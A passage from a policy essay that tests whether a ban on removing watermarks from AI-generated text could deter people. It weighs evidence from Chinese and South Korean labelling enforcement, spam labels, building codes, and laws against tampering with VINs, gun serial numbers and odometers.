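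Later announcements have much larger totals but cover many kinds of misconduct. In May the regulator sanctioned 98,000 accounts run by individuals and small publishers, mainly for not disclosing their sources, according to Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse*. The violations also included missing AI labels and fiction not marked as fiction, China Daily reported.

A campaign against mislabelled short videos followed, and by July platforms had removed 241,000 videos and penalised 21,000 accounts. The examples in Yicai's *短视频内容标注不规范 一批账号和平台被处置* (2026) are staged scenes presented as real life, such as a single father delivering meals with his child. Many of the videos may have involved actors and no AI, since the rules behind the campaign also require labels on dramatised scenes, marketing and reposts.

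A wider campaign against the misuse of AI also began in April. Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) reports that its first phase led to action against 26,000 accounts and more than 14,000 AI products. The targets included poor labelling, unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of AI training data. The regulator also had 1,300 AI-related goods taken off sale, which may have included removal tools. In the second phase it removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator's notice lists seven types of case, none of them about removing a mark, ranging from fake disaster footage to AI-run accounts that pose as real people.

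The examples that the regulator named in four of these announcements give a rough idea of its priorities.

| Announcement in 2026 | Reported total | Named accounts, shops and services | Named for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts | 17 | 4, all for tutorials or tools |
| April, services that failed to label | 3 services | 3 | 0 |
| July, mislabelled short videos | 21,000 accounts | 18 | 0 |
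| September, misuse of AI | 49,000 accounts | 27 | 0 |

Only four of the regulator's 65 named examples involved removing a mark, and all four were for offering to help others do it, not for removing a mark from one's own content. None of the 65 involved a text watermark. The regulator chose these examples to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all the cases involved removal.

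Some failures to label may also involve removal. If someone strips the mark from an AI video and posts it without a declaration, the regulator can punish the missing declaration without proving that a mark ever existed or that anyone removed it maliciously. That charge is easier to prove, which may explain why the removal ban rarely appears in the announcements.

It is difficult to tell whether any of this has deterred people. The totals cover punishments, not violations, so a rise could mean more offences or more policing. The severity of a penalty also varies greatly. Losing an account with a million followers may end someone's business, but a person with a throwaway account can open another.

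The short-video campaign relied more on correcting labels. Platforms fixed wrong labels or added missing ones 1.275 million times, about five times for every video they removed. These corrections can make labels more common even if nobody fears a penalty.

AI companies now routinely label content. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that major services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months of the rules. But its reporters found sellers openly offering to remove the labels, with simple tools starting at 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands of yuan. Sellers combined techniques such as cleaning metadata, converting files repeatedly and reposting content across platforms.

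Experts told Xinhua that the penalties were still unclear, which weakens the threat just as low odds of being caught do. After the February announcement, Xiaohongshu warned of "severe penalties" for tutorials on removing labels, according to TMTPost (2026). Removing listings may make the tools harder to find, but no published figures show whether fewer people now use them.

More effective marks can also increase the demand for removing them. A research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that hidden labels had helped investigators in one fake news case trace those responsible in 12 hours instead of the usual 72. That result gives anyone planning to spread fake news a good reason to strip the metadata first.

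### South Korea without a ban

Removal methods spread quickly in South Korea, where users face no penalty for removing a mark. Two weeks after the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, Digital Today found YouTube videos explaining how to erase the visible marks on content from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Nano Banana. Some methods needed only the editing tools built into Windows or a Mac. Reddit users were recommending dedicated removal tools, both free and paid.

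South Korea required AI companies to add marks but didn't ban people from removing them, so these guides aren't evidence that a removal ban fails. They show that the companies' duty to add marks gives users no reason to keep them. The guides also dealt with images and video, where a visible mark can spoil a picture that someone wants to use. An invisible watermark doesn't spoil a text in that way, so fewer people may look for a guide to removing it.

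Two days before the Act took effect, the lawmaker In-cheol Cho introduced a bill to close the gap. It would require people who post AI content to label it, require platforms to maintain the labels, and punish users who remove or damage them without good reason. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in February. If it passes, researchers could compare the number of removal guides and the share of marked posts before and after. That comparison would be a better test of deterrence than China's totals.

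### What happened with spam labels

Edwards bases her doubts about labelling duties partly on the "hopeless history of mandatory spam labelling". She gives no figures, but American measurements support her.

Before the United States had a federal spam law, several states required unsolicited advertisements to carry "ADV" in the subject line so recipients could filter them out. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission examined about 1,000 spam messages and found the label on 2% of them.

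The federal CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, required honest subject lines, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe, but not the ADV label. The email-security company MX Logic checked samples of unsolicited commercial email throughout that year and found that only about 3% complied. In 2005 the Commission advised Congress against a national ADV label, because it expected lawful businesses to use the label and see their messages filtered while illegal spammers ignored it.

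Enforcing a spam label should have been easier than enforcing a ban on watermark removal, because every recipient could see that the label was missing and had the message as proof. But investigators struggled to find senders who used false addresses and other people's computers. An investigator of watermark removal also has to find the person responsible, but must first show that the text had a watermark.

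In another respect, spam labels are a harsher test of deterrence. A spammer had to add a label that would persuade many readers to delete the message, whereas a chatbot user complies by leaving the provider's watermark in place. Low compliance among spammers therefore doesn't imply that most chatbot users would remove watermarks.

Businesses with names and addresses behaved very differently from the typical spammer. In a 2005 study, the Commission's staff signed up for email from leading online retailers and asked to unsubscribe, and 89% of the retailers honoured all the requests. A regulator could easily find these companies, and they had reputations to protect. They also had commercial reasons not to annoy their customers, so some would probably have stopped sending the emails even without a law.

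## How building and electrical codes work although they are easy to break

Building codes set minimum standards for parts of a house such as its frame, roof and fire exits, and electrical codes do the same for its wiring. Private organizations write model codes, which U.S. states and cities usually adopt with local changes. Anyone can ignore these codes in private, which is why defenders of a ban on removing watermarks like the comparison.

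Several people may come across bad wiring over the years, most of them without looking for violations. They find it because somebody wants them to approve the work, buy the house or pay for fire damage.

### One kitchen, rewired without a permit

A homeowner wants four more sockets in her kitchen and a new circuit for an electric oven. Her city requires a permit for the work, and she wants to avoid the fee and the wait.

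A homeowner who wants her kitchen wired without a permit first calls a licensed electrician. He may refuse, because the licensing authority can fine him or take away his licence, and the pay for one kitchen doesn't justify that risk. She then has to find someone less careful or do the work herself. Many American cities let owners wire the home they live in, but usually still require a permit.

The city learns about a job through the permit, which is a separate requirement from the code. *Residential Mechanical Permit*, guidance on heating and cooling work from Montgomery County, Maryland, lists small jobs that need no permit but must still comply with the code. Conversely, if the homeowner skipped the permit but wired her kitchen perfectly, she would break the permit rule without making anyone less safe.

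If she does get a permit, an inspector normally visits after the cables are in place but before anyone closes the walls. The inspector can see whether the cable is thick enough for the oven and whether each joint sits inside a protective box, and can withhold approval until the owner corrects any faults. If she skips the permit, she misses this visit, and no later check is as good because an inspector can still test the sockets but can't see the joints behind the plaster.

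Many electricity companies provide another check by refusing to connect a new house, or install a larger supply to an old one, until an inspector has approved the wiring. This kitchen already has power, so the homeowner needs nothing from the company. The check works better on builders, who can't sell many new houses without electricity, than on owners, who can easily renovate an old house without asking anybody.

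Suppose a homeowner joins two cables inside a wall without a junction box, and three years later the joint overheats and starts a fire. Her insurer may send an investigator, who finds the joint. Whether the insurer pays depends on the policy, and many policies cover an owner's carelessness. But Jo, Vallebueno and colleagues (2024) note in *Not (Officially) in My Backyard* that insurers may decline to cover the unpermitted parts of a property, and that lenders may refuse to finance it.

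An insurer that does pay can try to recover the money from whoever caused the fire. In a case that Minnesota Lawyer (2000) reported, an inspector traced a fire in an apartment building to a bag of charcoal on a tenant's balcony. The landlord's insurer paid for the damage and then sought repayment from the tenants. A handyman who wired a kitchen might face a similar claim if his wiring caused a fire.

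Even if the joint never causes a fire, it may cause her trouble when she sells the house. Many states require sellers to disclose defects they know about, and some disclosure forms ask about work done without permits. A buyer's home inspector who notices new sockets in an old kitchen can check the city's records. The buyer might demand a lower price or insist that she get a permit after the fact, which could mean opening the wall. If she lies on the form, a buyer who later finds the joint could sue her.

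### Negligence per se

If the fire injures a dinner guest, he can sue the homeowner. In an ordinary negligence claim, he has to show that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. The two sides might argue at length about how careful an amateur should be. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety rule itself establishes carelessness, so to prove carelessness the guest only has to show that the electrical code required a box around the joint and that there wasn't one.

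The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* on the doctrine lists the remaining requirements for his claim. The breach must be the proximate, or sufficiently direct, cause of his injury, so the bad joint is irrelevant if a faulty toaster started the fire. The rule must also exist to protect people like him from this kind of harm. He couldn't rely on the electrical code if he tripped over her toolbox, because the code's purpose isn't to prevent falls. Finally, the homeowner must have been able to avoid the breach by taking ordinary care.

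The missing permit probably wouldn't be enough either, since it was the joint that overheated. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor with no medical licence had injured her. New York's highest court similarly held that lacking a licence did not by itself show that he had treated her carelessly.

States differ on how much a violation proves in a negligence case. In Washington before 1986, a plaintiff could win by showing a violation of a statute, proximate cause and damages, without separately proving a lack of ordinary care (Court of Appeals of Washington, 1997). The legislature then abolished this doctrine, called negligence per se, for most rules. Under *RCW 5.40.050*, a violation is now normally only evidence of negligence, which a jury may weigh with everything else, but negligence per se still applies to a few subjects, including electrical fire safety, smoke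 alarms and drunk driving.

California takes a third approach. Its courts presume that a defendant who broke the rule was careless, but she can rebut the presumption by showing that she did what a reasonably careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

The differences are easier to see if the same renovation also included a staircase that is steeper than the building code allows.

| State | Bad joint causes a fire | Steep stair causes a fall |
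|---|---|---|
| One with the traditional doctrine | Carelessness established | Carelessness established |
| Washington | Carelessness established | Evidence that the jury may weigh |
| California | Carelessness presumed, but she can rebut it | Carelessness presumed, but she can rebut it |

Hiring a contractor doesn't always free the owner from liability. Older Washington decisions held permit holders liable when their contractors broke the permit's terms, no matter how careful the permit holders had been. The Court of Appeals of Washington (2003) found those decisions of limited use after the 1986 reform. But the plaintiff in that case also relied on a principle from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that a person with a legal duty to provide safeguards is liable if their contractor fails to provide them.

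All of this depends on somebody getting hurt or losing property. Most bad wiring joints never start a fire, so most people who make them are never sued.

### How often people skip the permit

Jo and colleagues at Stanford University estimated how many small backyard homes in San José, California, were built without permits. They compared satellite images from May 2016 and May 2020. A computer model sorted the city's 159,000 residential plots by how likely each was to have a new building, and human reviewers then examined a sample of 15,000. From these the team estimated that owners had built 1,336 detached backyard homes in four years. The city had issued permits for 291 of them, so 78% had no permit (95% confidence interval: 74% to 81%).

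The reviewers couldn't see inside, so some of these buildings may be studios or home offices. The unpermitted share fell to 59% in the most conservative check, which counted a building as permitted if the property had any of a much wider range of permits. But satellite images don't show garage conversions, which are cheaper and easier to hide, so Jo and colleagues expect the unpermitted share for all types of extra home to be higher.

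An unpermitted home isn't necessarily unsafe, and nobody inspected the buildings for the study. Some owners may have been avoiding the cost of permits, plan reviews and inspections, which for such a home is $3,000 to $4,700 in San José, according to Local Housing Solutions, a housing-policy website. Others may have had no legal option, since nearly a fifth of the unpermitted homes stood on plots that were too small under the rules in force until July 2018.

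Contractors, like homeowners, skip permits. Contractors usually do the work of replacing a furnace or air conditioner, which requires a permit in California. In the findings of a 2023 bill, the California Legislature cited official reports that as few as 10% of replacements get a permit, and that contractors meet the state's standards for installation quality as little as 15% of the time. *Poor Quality HVAC Installs Are Costing Us*, from the environmental group NRDC, also puts the permit rate at about 10%, which leaves some 315,000 installations without permits. *Mitsubishi Electric Comments on HVAC System Compliance* (Severance, 2018) quotes an estimate from the state's licensing board that 95% of furnace replacements have no permit.

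These figures are rougher than San José's, and Mitsubishi Electric has an interest in the rules because it sells heating equipment. But the figures consistently indicate that evasion is normal in this trade. They also make the reluctant electrician in the kitchen example look less typical, because the risk of losing a licence evidently doesn't stop many contractors from working without permits. Unpermitted kitchen wiring is harder to count than backyard homes or furnaces, since it doesn't show up in satellite images or in sales records for large equipment.

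### Whether codes reduce damage

Widespread evasion would matter less if codes still made buildings safer. The best evidence on whether they do comes from windstorms and wildfires, because a single one can test thousands of houses at once.

Florida had building codes long before Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes there in 1992. But construction practices and enforcement had deteriorated over the previous 20 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster* (2017). The state responded with the strict, statewide 2001 Florida Building Code, which emphasised wind resistance and took effect in March 2002.

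Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used insurance records to compare Florida houses built before and after the state adopted its code. The data covered about an eighth of Florida's homes, 593,663 claims between 2001 and 2010, and the wind speeds of 18 storms, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. Houses built to the new code suffered 53% less damage, or 72% less when their lower likelihood of a claim is also counted. Simmons and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar spent on construction saved about $6 in losses.

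A house from 2003 may have a better roof than one from 1983 simply because it is newer. *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* (Wolf and Takeuchi, 2026) accounts for this by focusing on houses built within a few years of the code change. It identifies damage from Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida in 2017, using repair permits and satellite and drone images of the blue tarpaulins that owners put over damaged roofs. In Lee County, 10.8% of houses built just before the change had wind damage, compared with 4.7% of those built just after.

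That gap of more than half is misleading because the two groups also differed in other ways, including age and location. *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (Kobe University, 2026) adjusts for these differences and finds that houses built under the code were about 22% less likely to be damaged, and that the damage was about 27% less severe. Both figures are much lower than 72%, though the two studies measured different things in different storms. The 22% is the more convincing estimate of the code's own effect in one hurricane.

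Both studies grouped houses by construction date without checking whether each one complied, so the "new code" group includes any houses whose builders cut corners. The estimates therefore measure the code's effect with any evasion included. For judging a rule that people can break, this is more useful than measuring the effect in compliant houses alone.

Better enforcement also seems to reduce losses. The working paper *Demonstrating the intensive benefit to the local implementation of a statewide building code* (2016) compared Florida's insurance losses with grades that rate each local building department, and found that strong local implementation reduced losses by a further 15–25%. The grades combine the strength of the local code with how well officials enforce it, so they don't measure enforcement alone. The paper also cites an earlier study that linked better grades to 10–20% lower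 hail losses in Missouri.

Wildfire damage allows a comparison between mandatory and voluntary building standards. California tightened its rules for homes in fire-prone areas after a 1991 fire in Oakland killed 25 people, and again in 2008. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) uses records of nearly all American homes exposed to wildfire between 2000 and 2020, including those that survived, to compare houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire. A house built in 2008 or later was 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40%.

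The improvement appeared in houses built immediately after each change in the rules. It did not appear in parts of California without the rules, or in other states, where public programmes encouraged owners to protect their homes voluntarily, so a general improvement in building methods is unlikely to explain it. Neighbours benefited too, because a house that doesn't catch fire can't spread fire to the houses around it.

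There is some evidence against codes. *Don't Blame Houston's Building Codes Either*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes codes that apparently led builders to aim for the official minimum instead of preparing for the actual hazard. Baylis and Boomhower also mention a small study of several hundred homes in a 2004 hurricane whose results conflict with those of Simmons and colleagues. The larger studies are more persuasive, but the standard a code sets still limits how much it can protect.

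### Turkey's building amnesty

Turkey had modern earthquake codes, but many buildings did not meet them. Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral* reports that in 2018 the country's urbanisation ministry acknowledged that half of all structures did not follow the regulations. Before an election that year, the government offered an amnesty that let owners legalise unregistered buildings by applying electronically and paying a fee.

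The ministry's guidance didn't mention any independent assessment of the building. Build Change's *2023 Turkey Needs Assessment and Post Disaster Recon* (2023) notes that the law made the owner entirely responsible for ensuring that the building could withstand an earthquake. In the kitchen example, this would be like the government abolishing the inspection and keeping only the lawsuit.

*Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had skirted code thanks to Erdogan policy* (Gauthier-Villars and Thomas, 2023) follows one building through this process. The Trend Garden Residence in Malatya was built in the late 1990s with 12 apartments. These were later divided into 42 smaller units, and the attic became a full seventh floor. A municipal official found no trace of an application for the work and said the city would probably have rejected one. In December 2019 the ministry granted amnesty to all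 42 units based on information from the applicant.

The certificate made the building look as if it had been checked, but it had not. The building collapsed in the earthquake of 6 February 2023 and killed 29 people. A pharmacist whose family had a shop on the ground floor knew about the amnesty but believed that the building had been thoroughly assessed first. "I'd be mad if I heard it wasn't," he told reporters.

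Engineers could not say whether the remodelling contributed to the collapse. The ground floor was also weak because it had a high ceiling and few walls. It is also unclear how many of the buildings that fell had received an amnesty. Medya News' *Erdoğan makes U-turn on Turkey's construction amnesty* gives a total of 3,152,000 certificates, 294,166 of them in the provinces that the earthquake hit. One building could have many certificates (the Trend Garden had 42), so these figures don't show how many buildings received an amnesty.

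There is better evidence that the codes worked where builders followed them. The earthquake news site Temblor reported that buildings that met Turkey's current earthquake code were less likely to collapse, although some did. Only about 5% of the 20,000 education buildings in the affected area collapsed or suffered moderate to severe damage. Many of the newer schools had international funding that supported compliance with the 2018 code.

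By early March, after more than 50,000 people had died in Turkey and Syria, the authorities had arrested more than 230 people, including contractors and developers. The New Arab's *Never on the stand* argues that the officials who licensed dangerous buildings have largely escaped punishment. Owners who applied for amnesty in 2018 had little reason to expect arrests. The government had extended the amnesty several times, and as late as October 2022 one of the president's allies was proposing another.

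### Why people comply

The homeowner has a reason to wire her kitchen safely, since she sleeps in the house, but the wildfire study suggests that an owner's interest in safety is a weak substitute for a rule. Owners outside the regulated areas also wanted their homes to survive and had plenty of advice on how to protect them, yet their newer houses showed no comparable improvement. Baylis and Boomhower suggest several reasons, including that people misjudge the risk and that insurers don't fully reward precautions. Self-interest could be stronger with kitchen fires, which may be easier to imagine than wildfires, but that is a guess.

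Buyers might supply some of the missing incentive by paying more for safer houses. In the years before Hurricane Irma, Florida houses built just after the 2001 code sold for about 1.7% more than similar houses built just before it. But Wolf and Takeuchi found a larger difference of 3.1% when they used 1992 as the dividing year, so buyers may have been paying for newer houses rather than safer ones.

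Product standards affect even homeowners who never apply for a permit, because most of the cable, sockets and circuit breakers in hardware shops already meet recognised safety standards, and unsafe ones are harder to find. California took this approach to roofs in 1999 with a statewide ban on roofing materials without a fire rating, which Baylis and Boomhower say made the roofing rules simpler to enforce. If no shop could sell cheap wooden shingles, officials no longer had to catch each owner who chose them. The researchers didn't measure the ban's effect separately from that of the other rules, so its contribution is a plausible inference. Product standards also don't prevent bad installation, such as a poor joint between two good cables.

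The effect of professional habit is harder to assess. An electrician who has put every joint in a box for 20 years will probably do it even without a permit or an inspector, because it takes him no extra thought. That could explain how a trade can ignore permits and still do mostly safe work. But California's heating contractors don't support this explanation, since they often failed to meet the installation standards as well as the permit rule. The improvements in Florida and in California's wildfire zones came mainly from new houses, which are built by professionals and also inspected, and the studies don't separate the effect of habit from that of inspection. In the wildfire zones, officials put most of their enforcement effort into new construction and little into existing homes.

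Fear of later discovery has the least direct evidence behind it. It didn't deter most of the people who built backyard homes in San José, but the satellite images can't show how many others gave up the idea or applied for a permit because they worried about a future sale. In Turkey, repeated amnesties gave owners good reason to think discovery would cost them only a fee. The 2023 California bill was meant to make discovery more likely. The state would have tracked sales of heating and cooling equipment alongside the compliance documents for each installation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 795* (2023). Officials would then have had a reason to ask where a furnace went if it had a sales record but no compliance documents.

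## Where the comparison with codes holds and where it fails

The defenders argue that a rule can be easy to break and still change behaviour. Their example is building and electrical codes, which people can easily break but which still change how people build, as the damage figures from Florida and California suggest.

Building and electrical codes change behaviour even though they are easy to break, so the ease of removing a watermark doesn't prove that a ban on removal would be useless. But the comparison doesn't show that a ban would work either. Rules requiring labels on spam were also easy to break, and nearly all spammers left the labels out.

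Gleichauf and Geer object that watermarks are easy to remove, and also that nothing alerts the owner when one is missing. The success of building and electrical codes doesn't address the second objection.

Codes work better for some kinds of construction than for others. The best evidence that they work comes from new houses, which professionals build and officials inspect, whereas most of the new backyard homes in San José apparently had no permit. If the comparison is sound, a ban on removing watermarks should deter best where professionals produce the text and someone inspects it.

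### A kitchen, a court filing and an anonymous post

Six features help to explain why codes work. Formal documents share several of them, and anonymous posts share almost none.

| Feature | Rewired kitchen | Court filing, journal article or company report | Anonymous post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting trace of the violation | The bad joint stays in the wall | None in the text, though drafts and chats may survive | None in the text, and drafts are out of reach |
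| Known owner and place | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Later event that forces a check | Sale, fire or insurance claim | Opposing lawyers, reviewers or auditors examine the content | Rarely any |
| Gain from complying | A safer home | Little | None |
| Licensed professionals | Often | Lawyers and auditors, but few scientists | No |
| Harm traceable to the violation | Often | Usually only to a false statement | Rarely |

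Of all texts, a court filing is most like a building, because a lawyer signs it, the court keeps it under a case number, and the other side has a strong reason to look for faults. In a 2023 case against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem without a watermark, because they couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting the fake decisions and then standing by them, but saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

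A journal article also has named authors and stays on the record permanently, and the journal can retract it years later. Most scientists depend on their reputation, even though few need a licence to publish. Directors answer for a listed company's annual report, and auditors examine its accounts. But the auditors check whether the figures are right and have little reason to ask who drafted the text around them.

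A removed watermark is harder to detect than faulty wiring, even in a court filing. An electrician who opens a kitchen wall can see that a joint isn't in a junction box, without knowing who did the wiring or what was there before. But a judge reading a brief that has no watermark can't tell whether it ever had one.

It is also hard to blame any harm on the missing watermark. A bad electrical joint can heat up and start a fire. But if a client loses a case because the brief cites an invented decision, an intact watermark would have helped her only if somebody had tested the brief and acted on the result. Removing a watermark is therefore more like skipping the permit than like making the bad joint, because it takes away a chance to catch the fault but doesn't create it.

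A homeowner who follows the code gets a safer house, but a writer who leaves a watermark in place gets almost nothing, because the benefit goes to readers. However, leaving a watermark in place is free, while proper wiring costs money, so people with nothing to hide have little reason to resist a removal ban.

### Vehicle identification numbers

Codes specify how to build things, whereas a ban on removing watermarks forbids destroying an identifier. American law already bans destroying the identifiers on cars and guns, and those bans are a closer comparison.

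| Identifier | State of mind for the main offence | How violations come to light | Can an inspector see the tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle identification number | Knowing removal or alteration | Checks of titles, parts and databases | Often |
| Firearm serial number | Knowing possession of a gun with a removed or altered number | Police recover the gun | Usually |
| Odometer reading | Intent to change the mileage shown | An earlier record shows a higher mileage | Often not |

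A thief who wants to resell a stolen car has reason to change its vehicle identification number (VIN). Under section 511 of the federal criminal code (OpenJurist, *18 USC 511*), anyone who "knowingly" removes or alters the number faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to deceive.

The section protects honest workers through exemptions instead. A scrap dealer may destroy the numbers on the cars he crushes, and a mechanic may remove a number if the repair requires it, but neither is exempt if he knows that the car or part is stolen. The Department of Justice's *Altering Or Removing Motor Vehicle Identification Numbers* adds that Congress didn't intend the exemptions as a loophole for "chop shops", which break up stolen cars for their parts.

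A removal ban for text could borrow this arrangement and exempt editors and translators unless they know that a client plans to deceive someone. But the exemption would have to cover far more people, because almost everybody who works with text rewrites it, while only a few trades destroy VINs as part of the job. Unlike a scrap dealer destroying a VIN, an editor also cannot see the mark being removed.

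Changed VINs are discovered partly because the number appears in several places. Since the 1987 model year, makers of some frequently stolen car lines have also had to put it on major parts, so a thief who swaps the dashboard plate may overlook a door. The number is also in official records. When a buyer in Wisconsin applies for a new title to a car from another state, officials look up the VIN in a national database, according to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Wisconsin DMV identified nearly 6,000 vehicles with odometer rollback* (2025).

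A text watermark is spread through a document in a similar way, but a chatbot can rewrite every sentence in response to one request. There is also no registry of texts that should have a watermark, whereas motor-vehicle departments keep a registry of cars.

### Firearm serial numbers

National figures on VIN tampering are scarce, but better figures exist for guns. Federal law requires manufacturers and importers to put a serial number on each gun. Section 922(k) makes it a crime to knowingly possess a gun whose number has been removed or altered, and prosecutors don't have to show who did it or why.

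A federal judge in West Virginia objected to this in a ruling reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. He contrasted the manufacturers' duty, which regulates commerce, with a ban on mere possession, which applies even if the owner never sells the gun. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the ban, partly because it thought a law-abiding person has no reason to knowingly possess such a gun. That reasoning doesn't apply to text that has lost its watermark, because translators and copy editors produce such text every day and their clients possess it.

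Police usually find defaced guns while investigating something else. In April 2020, Gregory Stump exchanged gunfire with another person in Morgantown, West Virginia. Officers later stopped his car, found drugs on him, obtained a warrant and found a gun with an obliterated serial number in the car. A jury acquitted him of possessing a gun as an unlawful drug user but convicted him over the serial number, under a provision much like section 922(k), and the judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Galeotti and Romano, 2025), the government's response to his Supreme Court petition, describes the case.

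Stump's case helps defenders of removal bans, because only the charge based on the serial number succeeded, and the other charge failed. But that charge depended on visible evidence of removal. A filed-off number leaves damaged metal where an officer expects to find a number, so the gun itself shows that somebody removed it. *General Findings*, a report by ATF, the federal firearms agency, on guns traced in 1999, notes that examiners can sometimes restore the number. A stripped text looks like any other text, and nobody can recover the original word choices from the new ones.

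An altered or obliterated serial number can also lengthen the sentence for other gun offences. The Fifth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, described a four-level increase in the offence level that applies whether or not the defendant knew about the tampering. In an older case on Justia, prosecutors dropped the serial-number charge in a plea deal, but the tampering still lengthened the defendant's recommended sentence, although he said he hadn't known about it.

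Legislators could treat watermark removal the same way, as grounds for a heavier penalty in a fraud case rather than as a separate crime. They would have to require knowledge, since a fraudster's innocent copy editor might have destroyed the watermark. They would also need a different test for removal, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission's wording covers numbers that are illegible or unrecognisable "to the unaided eye", and readers cannot see a text watermark even when it is intact.

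Most guns police recover still have their serial numbers. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) covers 1.92 million guns that police asked the agency to trace between 2017 and 2021. ATF identified a purchaser for 77% of them. It couldn't identify one for 2.5% because the serial number was partial, incomplete or obliterated. The 1999 report found obliterated numbers on 9% of semiautomatic pistols, but it looked only at 11 cities that regularly submitted such guns, so the two figures don't show a decline.

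The ban may explain the low figure, since filing off a number takes little skill, but criminals may also have little reason to do it. A trace leads to the gun's last known buyer from a licensed dealer, who is often not the person caught with it. In 2022 and 2023, the purchaser and the possessor were the same person for only about 13% of traced guns, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. Another 31% had no known possessor.

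Federal prosecutors seldom make a section 922(k) violation the main charge. TRAC's *Federal Weapons Prosecutions Rise for Third Consecutive Year*, based on Justice Department records, lists 26 such prosecutions in the 2017 fiscal year, out of 8,236 under the main federal gun laws, and 168 over five years. These counts exclude cases in which 922(k) was a secondary charge. They also exclude all state prosecutions, and Sauer and colleagues note that 41 states have similar bans. Still, prosecutors seem to use the federal ban mostly to add a charge to cases that began with another crime.

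Homemade guns, which people assemble from parts, are the equivalent of open-weight models because they generally have no serial number to remove. ATF received 1,629 suspected homemade guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. The 2021 figure is about twice the average number of traces that failed each year because of a damaged or incomplete serial number. By 2023 the increase since 2017 had reached almost 1,600%, according to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*.

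The removal ban probably explains little of that rise. Homemade guns also let buyers avoid background checks, and ATF had trained police to recognise and report them. But the figures illustrate how an identification system can become less effective even when almost nobody removes the existing identifiers.

### Odometer readings

The odometer is the best comparison of the three, because a buyer who sees 30,000 miles on the dashboard can't tell from the number that it was rolled back from 80,000.

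Federal law forbids resetting or altering an odometer with intent to change the mileage it shows. According to the law firm Shouse Law, it also forbids selling, advertising or installing devices that make an odometer show a false mileage. Heavier remedies require proof of a more culpable state of mind. A criminal conviction requires a knowing and wilful violation, and a buyer who sues for triple damages must prove intent to defraud.

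Odometer law makes an exception for repairs. A mechanic may replace a broken odometer, but if he can't preserve the reading, he must set the new one to zero, and the owner must attach a notice to the door frame giving the old mileage. A similar rule for text would allow an editor to destroy a watermark as long as she added a note that AI had helped write the document. That would be a duty to label, and it would work only if she knew about the watermark.

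A 1986 law requires sellers to state the mileage on the title when a car changes hands, so investigators can detect an odometer rollback when a later reading is lower than an earlier one. *The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002), a study by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, used such records to estimate that a car had a 3.47% chance of a rollback in its first 11 years. That came to about 452,000 cases a year, each costing the buyer an average of $2,336.

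Very few odometer rollbacks led to a federal conviction. If rollbacks had continued at that rate from 1990 to 2001, there would have been about 5.4 million. NHTSA's completed cases over the same years involved 12,806 vehicles, or roughly one in 420, and led to 138 convictions. The Justice Department took only cases that involved at least 100 vehicles or showed a pattern of fraud, so someone who rolled back a single car faced little risk of federal prosecution. Convicted defendants faced two to six years in prison, but courts ordered them to repay an average of only about $315 per vehicle, roughly a seventh of the average loss.

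It isn't clear how many rollbacks the odometer law prevented. NHTSA had no figures from before the 1986 law, so it couldn't make a before-and-after comparison. When it surveyed state motor-vehicle departments in 1997, only seven had any information suggesting that the new disclosure rules were deterring fraud. The odometer law therefore shows that a government can run such a ban for decades and catch some large offenders, but defenders of a watermark ban also need evidence that such bans deter people.

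The vehicle-history company Carfax estimated in December 2025 that 2.45 million cars on American roads had rolled-back odometers, 14% more than a year earlier (Claims Journal, 2025). Carfax sells reports that reveal rollbacks, so it has an interest in the problem. It said digital odometers and cheap tools had made tampering easier, a plausible explanation for text as well as cars. It added that more frequent mileage records were making tampering easier to spot.

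Wisconsin's investigators identified 5,961 suspect vehicles in 2024, up from 1,736 in 2023, and revoked 20 wholesale dealers' licences. Better detection may explain some of the increase. One investigator, Joel Ingebrigtson, warned that as the fraud spreads, dealers may start committing it to keep up with dishonest competitors. Freelance writers could face the same pressure if their rivals hide AI use and charge less.

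A watermark is also worth less to a reader than an odometer reading is to a car buyer. Buyers pay more for a car with lower mileage, so NHTSA could estimate how much they lose when the reading is false. Policy Circle's *AI watermarks erase human authors twice, while claiming to protect authenticity* argues that a watermark shows only that a model was involved in producing the text. A court would therefore struggle to calculate what a reader lost when the watermark was removed.

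### Whether more checks would rescue the ban

Defenders can reply that governments created many of the checks that make codes and odometer laws work, and could create similar checks for text. NHTSA recommended that more states record each car's mileage every year, because frequent readings make rollbacks less profitable.

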